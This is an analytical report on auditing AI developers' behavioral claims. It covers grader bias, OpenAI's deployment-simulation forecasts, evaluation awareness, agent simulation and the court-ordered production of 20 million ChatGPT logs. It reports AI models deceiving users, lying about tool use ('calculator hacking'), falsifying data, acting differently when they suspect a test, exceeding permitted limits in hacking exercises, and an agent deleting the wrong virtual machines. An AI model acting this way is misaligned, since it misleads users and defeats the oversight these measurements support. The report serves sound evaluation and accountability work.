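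All of these remedies treat human judgment as correct. When OpenAI checked the model that grades GPT-5's factual accuracy, people agreed with it on only 75% of the claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging its own grader. When a developer's published claim is disputed, independent experts should settle disagreements between the grader and people without knowing which verdict came from the model.

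When experts still disagree, the auditor should report the rate under more than one rule for counting violations. Suppose three clinicians review 100 flagged replies, and 40 are violations according to all three, while 75 are violations according to at least one. An official who has to prove a claim false should count the 40, and a developer who has to prove it true should count the 75. The disagreement doesn't matter if both counts lead to the same verdict.

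### Graders with a stake in the result

Developers often use their own models as graders, and a model may be lenient toward replies that resemble its own. SpecEval deliberately used each developer's model as a grader to stop developers from blaming a low score on an outsider's misreading. But an auditor who wants an accurate violation rate has reason to avoid using the developer's model.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 public prompts, with an OpenAI model as judge. They acknowledged that the judge might favor OpenAI models. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

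A better check is to compare the ranking with one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic. The 11 models that appeared in both rankings were in nearly the same order, which makes a very large bias toward OpenAI unlikely. A smaller bias is still possible, because a grader that missed a third of the violations by OpenAI's models could make all of their rates too low while leaving the order mostly intact. An auditor could test for this by having graders from several companies judge the same replies, then using human labels to measure each grader's errors on each company's models.

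Training a model to satisfy a grader creates another risk, because the model may also learn which faults the grader misses. If the same grader then measures the result, users may not see some of the reported improvement. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to reward GPT-5 during training. It then reported that sycophancy in live traffic had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. For mental health, it used the same written categories to teach the model and to track its progress. A grader that played no part in training would give a fairer measurement.

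Developers may also check their graders selectively. When GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test of hateful content, OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had penalized the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. When an earlier model failed some tests involving images and self-harm, OpenAI again found false flags. In GPT-5.5's deception results, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had made some true statements look invented, possibly more often for one model than for the other. These explanations are plausible, but each followed a disappointing score. If developers check good scores less carefully, the published rates will tend to be too low.

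### How far to trust a developer's own rates

The best argument for relying on these rates is that nobody else can measure them. OpenAI can grade hundreds of thousands of recent conversations, while outside researchers must use public collections that are often years old. OpenAI can also read the full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, its average error in predicting live rates of deception and similar misbehavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user.

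OpenAI has also published unflattering results, including the 7.7% deception rate for GPT-5.1 and the finding that Astra is harder to monitor, which it probably would have left out if it were inventing its numbers.

The objection is that a developer can make a rate look better without inventing anything, by choosing what counts as deception or bias, which conversations to include, which model does the grading, and which results to publish. Williams and colleagues note that the rates in their own study are outputs of a fixed grading procedure that "may be imperfect", a caveat missing from OpenAI's phrase "deceptive 1.6% of the time".

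These numbers are therefore better evidence of large changes than of exact levels. Modest grading errors could not explain a fall from 7.7% to 1.6%. But a claim of "under 0.01%" could be wrong by a factor of ten if the grader misses most violations, and OpenAI has published nothing that rules this out.

A developer could fix much of this by publishing how many replies it graded, how many the grader flagged, how many flagged and unflagged replies people reviewed, and how many violations those reviewers found in each group. It could also publish the grader's instructions and the cutoff. None of this would require releasing any conversations, and an official could demand the same figures in a written report.

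## Replaying real conversations through a new model: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Until a developer releases a model, it can't measure the model's behavior in live traffic and has to rely on tests. In a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues at the company examined how well two kinds of test predict a model's behavior after release. One is the set of difficult prompts behind many of the numbers in OpenAI's system cards. The other is deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model. The researchers compared the results of both with rates they measured in ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that comparison without the company's logs.

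### How the simulation works

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions that match the live service as closely as they can manage. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, freeze the graders' instructions and count the violations in each category to forecast its rate. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's live conversations to check how accurate the forecasts were.

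If a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and then asked a follow-up question, GPT-5.4 answers only the follow-up in the simulation. GPT-5.2's earlier answer stays in the conversation, even though GPT-5.4 might have answered the first question differently and changed the rest of the conversation. The researchers tried simulating several replies in a row but found no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

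The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four successive ChatGPT models: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and exclude business accounts, temporary chats and the other traffic listed earlier. Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and the other nine cover what it calls misalignment, such as inventing search results.

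The same automated grader produced both the forecasts and the live rates, so the study shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's later labels, but not how accurate those labels are.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has one known success. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The researchers later audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that doing so beforehand would have revealed the problem. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the live conversations found nothing new. The researchers take this as evidence that no new misbehavior occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. But they assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and finding calculator hacking, which was fairly common, is little evidence that it would.

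### How accurate the forecasts were

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team therefore could not have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the results, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

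Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in violations per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

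The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. A developer that promised fewer than 1 such reply in 1,000 would have kept its promise with GPT-5.2 and broken it with GPT-5.4, and the simulation would have predicted the breach in advance. The method failed worst on calculator hacking, where it forecast a steep fall but the live rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

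OpenAI emphasizes that the simulation correctly predicted whether the live rate of a prohibited kind of content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. These were the cases, across three releases, in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts were right in seven of the 13. But only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers reconstructed the other nine after the fact. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. No model failed any of the prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts were right in seven.

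Some of the correct predictions rest on very few violations. For extremism, the forecast rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. With 200,000 replies in each simulation, one violation in the first and two in the second would produce roughly those rates.

OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates, calculated on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviors. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because live rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecast that separated the rare behaviors from the common ones would have produced a high correlation. By the published figures, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone was about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's live rates unchanged as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

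The researchers had expected the simulation to beat this forecast of no change, but it did not. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the simulation were no better, was 0.66. Their scoring rule measures how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were right, so it penalizes mistakes about common behaviors most heavily. Fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score the most, and without that category the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast.

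Williams and his co-authors point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of these 11 categories, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. Using the previous model's rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it can't warn anyone about one. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only for those.

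The evidence favoring the simulation over the difficult prompts is stronger, but how strong depends on the version of the analysis. The forecasts from before the release gave a p-value of 0.13, which is weak evidence, and the April forecasts gave 0.006. After seeing the live results, the researchers found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they caution against treating this final result as confirmation.

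OpenAI's blog post about the study leaves out much of this. It says the company registered its GPT-5.4 predictions in advance, but not that it revised them after the release. It compares the simulation with the previous model's rates only for the large changes and does not mention the failed overall test. It gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be "roughly 10x larger", which would be a factor of about 15, while the paper reports 21. The median is accurate, but for GPT-5.4, predicting no change would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

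The direction of the errors matters as much as their size to anyone who wants to use such forecasts in advertising. GPT-5.4's live rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories and less than half the forecast in none. A developer could plausibly offer a simulation as its reasonable basis for a claim about a model with no live traffic yet. But if OpenAI had promised to keep each GPT-5.4 rate below twice its forecast, it would have broken that promise in those five categories.

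### Changed conversations or an unfaithful copy

A forecast based on old conversations can fail in two ways. People may talk to the new model about different things, which is a distribution shift, or the simulation may not reproduce the conditions of the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own live deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

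forecast ÷ live rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ live rate)

The first factor measures the effect of changes in the conversations, because the model and the simulated environment stay the same. In the second factor, the model and the mix of conversations match live use, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment.

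Differences between the simulated environment and the live service caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that generates ChatGPT's live replies, and they say they have since fixed this.

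The finding is useful to auditors because they can repair an environment but can't collect next year's conversations in advance. Conversations from a few months earlier were a fairly good substitute for current ones. But the study covered one product, and each model resembled the one before it. If a new model is the first that can book flights, people will start asking it to, and old logs won't contain those requests.

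OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the simulation now matches live use more closely. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misalignment, although several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance. The card also reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the GPT-5.4 forecast predicted only about a twentieth of the calculator hacking found in live use.

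### Which weeks to audit

Williams and colleagues often found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models.

An audit of a few weeks can therefore give the wrong answer about a longer period, however many replies it includes. Suppose a developer claims a violation rate below 50 per 100,000 replies over 12 weeks with equal traffic. The true rate is 30 in eight of the weeks and 80 in the other four, so the average is about 47 and the claim is true. An auditor who sampled only two of the four bad weeks would find a rate of about 80 and reject the claim. Sampling a million more replies from the same two weeks would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. The usual confidence interval accounts for the random selection of replies within those weeks, but not for the choice of weeks.

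A company that helps choose the dates could just as easily steer an audit toward its good weeks. The auditor should spread the sample over the whole period the claim covers, or pick days at random and tell the company afterward. A weekly breakdown would let readers spot a bad month that they couldn't see in an average. The auditor should also ask for a dated list of changes to the standing instructions and safety filters, since these may explain a sudden jump in the results.

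This also affects the study's results. Its live rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after release. A forecast that looks wrong for those weeks might be more or less accurate over the model's whole time in use.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A test can also mislead because a model may recognize that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model read complete conversations and judge whether each was a test or real use.

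It classed 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the share was 98.9% to 100% in every group, including ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks. The tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

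This shows that the model can recognize tests when asked, but not whether it thinks about them unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched its reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of live conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of samples from a group of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims. Most of the statements in the scheming tests came from one of the 15 datasets, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. In eight of the other datasets, the model never mentioned being tested.

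Reasoning about grading or oversight in general, which OpenAI calls metagaming, was more common. It appeared in 62% of the scheming samples and in 76% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), compared with 0.12% of live conversations.

A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass nearly all of these conventional tests and still misbehave in about 95% of live conversations. The study does not show that GPT-5.2 did this. An automated monitor judged that metagaming often influenced GPT-5.2's decisions in the alignment tests, but it relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision.

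Outside testers have had the same problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

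Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. In its reasoning, Astra often wrote that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had concluded that nothing was real, the test would overstate the danger. The institute, which was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, noted that in earlier incidents other models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

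### What a system card can support

The study gives regulators a rare chance to compare system-card scores with live rates for the same models. The two differ widely, as OpenAI warns they will. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21% of the difficult prompts, more than 300 times its rate of 0.063% in live replies. A perfect score also doesn't mean a live rate of zero. GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of the difficult prompts about nonviolent crime and similar wrongdoing, but it broke those rules in about 11 of every 100,000 live replies.

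Difficult prompts can even mispredict whether a failure rate will rise or fall. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in live use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 16 and the simulation in 20.

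A system card can therefore support the claim that a new model scored better on a named set of difficult prompts, but those scores are weak evidence that customers will encounter fewer violations. A company that uses them to advertise a "safer" model should expect an official to ask for violation rates in real use. Testers still need difficult prompts to find very rare failures, since OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

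Unlike an ordinary test score, a published forecast is a prediction that anyone with the logs can later check. OpenAI has not yet managed to do this consistently. In its GPT-5.6 card, the company says it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with live results because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It promises to prioritize such checks in future.

Changes in procedure can make comparisons between forecasts misleading. OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in its card for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 in its card for GPT-5.6, an apparent drop of 85%. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same procedure, it found no statistically significant change, so most of the apparent drop must have come from changes in how it measured harassment. An official who wants to hold a developer to a forecast should require it to keep the old graders and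 software until the live results are available.

### WildChat, a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat. Its creators gave users free access to OpenAI's models on a public website in return for permission to publish their anonymized conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in a sample of these conversations, the typical error was a factor of 2.44, as mentioned earlier, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower live rate in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

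Some predictions miss by much more than the typical error. In their companion study of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. If a company claimed a violation rate below 0.1%, an outsider whose WildChat estimate was 0.3% would have learned little, since the true rate could easily be below 0.1%. An estimate of 2% would be a good reason to demand the logs.

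WildChat can also expose faults that did not exist when the conversations took place. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as in live use, although the users had been talking to much older models. For finding such faults, the age of the collection matters less than whether its prompts give the new model an opportunity to misbehave.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. In the paper, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll's figures for the same comparison, 3.6 and 4.0, are higher because they included two more models, o3 and GPT-5. In both analyses, most of the error remained even when the grader could see the reasoning, so access to recent conversations would help an outsider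 more than access to the reasoning, except for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work. They report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. An error factor cannot be less than 1, so this would mean factors of about 37 or more in those six categories, which would push the average for all eight misalignment categories far above the 3.6 they report. They must have calculated the two figures differently, and they do not explain how. The safest reading is that WildChat is a poor guide to these behaviors. These behaviors include false claims about using a tool, and promises about such claims are among the easiest for a developer to quantify.

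The collection's contents help explain this. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Its users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, notes that WildChat's users were anonymous and that heavy users dominate. Some may have come because the site required no OpenAI account, or to test the limits on explicit or prohibited content.

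A newer release has more recent conversations but also has its own problems. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times, describes a version with conversations up to July 2025. The public can download only those that a filter did not flag as toxic, so an auditor who used it to measure harassment would miss many of the most relevant conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which tracks how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes late in the collection from automated prompts that repeated the same template. To avoid most of them, its analysis excludes the newest data, from September 2024 onward.

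It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts live rates for other companies' models. All the comparisons involve OpenAI's models, and the conversations come from people who chose to use them. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public collections against their own logs. An official could ask each company to run its model on the same 100,000 public conversations and publish the results next to its live rates. Outsiders would then know how far to trust WildChat for that company without anyone having to release private conversations.

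### Simulating agents

Agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. It is often impossible to re-create all the files, programs and network services as they were at the time of the original task. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

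Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to run a command, the simulator generates a plausible result. To keep the results realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

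To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real continuation of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions of both the simulator and the judge, and GPT-5.4 was used for both. In OpenAI's next two system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated continuation about 42% of the time.

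The original conversation is also less useful when the new model takes different steps from the old one. This is a serious weakness, because a new kind of misbehavior is likely to involve steps that the old model never took.

The best evidence that the method works for agents comes from the GPT-5.6 card. The simulation indicated that seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one real case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and wiped three others instead.

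For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation forecast about half as many severe flags as for Sol, but Astra also seemed more likely to suspect it was being tested. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI discounts the comparison with the original traffic because several different models produced it, and notes that metagaming was about equally common in simulated and real use. When the company excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This strengthens the comparison, but it cannot remove cases where Astra suspected a test without writing that down.

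Simulation also covers only the situations in the sample. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on difficult hacking exercises in a test environment. Replaying employees' everyday coding tasks would probably not have predicted the break-in, even with perfectly simulated tools.

Work outside OpenAI points to similar limits. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. Running 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But the simulation uses artificial responses in place of tools that would change real records. Nubank uses it to decide which versions are worth trying, and still decides whether to deploy based on results with real customers.

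In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control smart homes, where researchers can check outcomes with independent physical measurements. An agent could complete its task in software and report success while the device did something else. The team used earlier physical trials to learn which conditions made a simulated success unreliable, then finalized their predictions before testing a control path they had never measured. The predictions beat a simpler method in all 11 test sessions. Their system can also withhold a verdict or call for a physical test when a simulated success is insufficient evidence. An auditor of coding agents could similarly accept simulated results for tasks where the simulator has matched real use before, and require live logs for the rest.

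## Twenty million ChatGPT conversations ordered into evidence

A federal court in New York has made OpenAI give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the company wanted to keep private. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the court now handles that suit together with similar ones from other news publishers and book authors. The plaintiffs say, among other things, that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their work word for word. None of them is asking the court to test a behavioral claim, but to find out how often ChatGPT copies articles, the parties had to settle how many conversations to draw, who should pick them and how to protect the people who wrote them. A regulator checking a developer's behavioral claims would face the same questions.

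### Choosing the sample

In May 2024 the news publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court brief that it couldn't simply search for them because it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only limited metadata, such as the date, is searchable. To find every mention of the Times, it would have had to decompress billions of conversations, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

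The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about the size of the sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, or 5 million for each of 24 months. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to retrieve and de-identify 20 million conversations and about 36 weeks for 120 million. The publishers eventually accepted 20 million, which the court put at less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI had retained.

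The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant material. At those rates, samples of different sizes would yield:

| Conversations in the sample | Relevant ones at 0.001% | Relevant ones at 0.006% | 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
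| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 84,000 | 2% to 1% |

Twenty million conversations were plenty for estimating one overall rate, but the sample of 120 million would have been more useful for tracking changes over time. Spread evenly over 24 months, the smaller sample would include only about 8 to 50 relevant conversations a month, compared with 50 to 300 in the larger one.

An auditor who draws equal monthly samples has to weight each month by its traffic, however, because ChatGPT grew quickly. Suppose it had 100 million conversations in an early month, with 10 violations per million, and a billion in a later month, with one per million. Pooling 5 million conversations from each month would give a rate of 5.5 violations per million, but the true rate for the two months together is about 1.8.

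The counts in the table also depend on what "relevant" means. The publishers later argued that 14% to 24% of the logs were relevant, because a study of ChatGPT use had classified that share of conversations as information-seeking. By that definition, the sample would contain 2.8 million to 4.8 million relevant conversations. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) objected that a question about how to poach an egg is irrelevant to the publishers' claims.

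The publishers chose the conversations from a list with metadata that OpenAI gave them, and in August 2025 they sent back a list of the nearly 20 million they wanted. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the selection as random. If OpenAI had made the selection, the publishers would have had to trust it not to leave out embarrassing conversations. With their own list, they could ask it to account for any that were missing. OpenAI was protected too, because the publishers could not see the text and pick the worst examples. But the publishers still depended on OpenAI's list, since they could not select a conversation that wasn't on it.

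### What the sample left out

The sample covers consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It excludes ChatGPT's business and education versions and the API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models directly. A low rate of copying in this sample would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate in products other companies have built on the same models.

Most conversations that users had deleted were also gone. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. It also removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and for some business customers it never stores them.

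On May 13, 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had opposed a "preserve everything" order, citing its users' deletion requests and privacy laws around the world. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The order came too late to save chats deleted before about mid-April 2025, which included most of those that users had deleted from the sampled period.

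Users may be more likely to delete the chats an auditor most wants to see, which would bias the surviving logs in a way that random deletion would not. A teenager, for example, might delete a conversation about self-harm before a parent finds it. If users delete 10% of conversations, and violations are five times as common in those as in the rest, the true rate is 1.4 times the rate in the surviving logs. A larger sample of those logs would not correct the underestimate.

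OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025 because the publishers insisted on it. If that data includes deleted chats, comparing them with chats users kept would show whether deletion hides violations. But OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations.

A regulator who plans ahead could ask for much less than the court did. The company could set aside a random one in 1,000 conversations as they take place and keep them for a fixed period, even if the user deletes them. This would still override some users' choices to delete, but the rest of the conversations would follow the usual rules.

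### OpenAI's refusal and the court's orders

The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations but not on how much of it OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI expected to search the sample and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. On October 14, 2025, the publishers demanded all 20 million. OpenAI refused, and the next day the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to order OpenAI to produce the full sample.

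Wang ruled for the publishers in an order dated November 7. In a passage quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, she faulted OpenAI for not explaining why existing protections, including its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs, were inadequate. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined in early December. She reasoned that conversations containing the publishers' work were relevant to their claims and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defense. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes, and the other conversations are evidence of that. She soon ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the book authors.

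District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A district judge reviews this kind of order only for those faults, so Stein did not have to decide whether full production was the best solution. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he also held that a court has no duty to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

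The ruling may matter in cases about how chatbots behave. The law professor Matthew Sag said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that he "absolutely" expects similar requests in lawsuits that accuse chatbot companies of psychologically abusing teenagers.

### Whether the safeguards protect users

Wang and Stein relied on three safeguards. The parties had cut the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify them, and a protective order limited who could see them and for what purpose. OpenAI told users that only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and hired technical consultants would have access. OpenAI later added controls meant to stop them from copying or printing material that was not directly relevant.

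Stein also considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government secretly records. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* quotes the judge describing the conversations as ones "which users voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI".

OpenAI (2025) responded to each safeguard in an updated objection filed in December 2025. It argued that choosing 20 million conversations instead of billions was no comfort to the people whose conversations were chosen. It also said that its de-identification process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code.

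De-identified text can also reveal who wrote it. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI used this example against the Times. But AOL had released its data to everyone, while the protective order limits the ChatGPT logs to a small group that a judge can punish for misusing them. That makes it much less likely that anyone will identify a user, although strangers can still read the conversations.

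OpenAI cited *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an insider-trading case, to support this last point. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sought thousands of wiretapped calls involving hundreds of innocent people. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant calls, and that a protective order was not enough because it didn't prevent the initial disclosure to the agency. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls in secret. A company resisting a regulator would probably still cite *Rajaratnam*, because the party seeking the conversations there was a government agency. The Times case doesn't settle when an agency can obtain users' conversations.

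OpenAI also accused the court of applying a double standard, because Wang had earlier refused to make the Times produce records of its own use of AI tools. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 log entries for legally protected material, which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours and could cost upwards of $1 million. Wang found those logs irrelevant to the central issue, so the two rulings do not directly conflict. At the court's estimated pace of about one minute per entry, a similar review of 20 million conversations would take about 325,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work. The ChatGPT users had to rely on automated de-identification instead, and they had no say in the matter, whereas the Times had lawyers to argue for its records.

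OpenAI improved that process. It had designed the original version for a smaller production, and in November it told Wang that if she insisted on the whole sample, it would try to strengthen the process, which would take about two more weeks. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* now says the process was meant to mask "other private information" as well as identifying details.

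Stronger de-identification can make a test of behavior less accurate. If a user mentions a rare disease and de-identification removes its name, a grader can't tell whether ChatGPT's advice was dangerous. OpenAI suspected a similar problem in its deception results for GPT-5.5. An auditor can estimate how much accuracy is lost by having a few approved people inside the company grade the same conversations before and after de-identification.

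### Could a search replace the full sample?

OpenAI proposed to produce far fewer conversations by searching the sample for agreed terms and for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also appear in the publishers' articles. The publishers would receive the matching conversations. For the rest, they would receive only classifier metadata, which are labels assigned by software, such as the kind of help a user wanted. Wang had already told the parties to use classifiers and other non-content information to investigate the API logs.

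This is a reasonable way to look for word-for-word copying, because a long run of matching words is almost the definition of the violation, but it works less well for close paraphrases. The publishers also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. OpenAI replied that the parties had already used such searches elsewhere in the case.

The proposal would not work for most tests of behavior. If ChatGPT falsely says that it has checked a website, the sentence may look exactly like a true one, so no search term can separate them. A label such as "medical advice" describes the subject of a conversation but doesn't show whether the advice was safe. Labels would still help an auditor to see what people use the chatbot for and to sample more heavily from risky subjects. A classifier that looked for violations directly would be a grader, and someone would have to check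 its errors against the text. (Anthropic's Clio does more than attach labels, and can analyze conversations without giving outsiders the text.)

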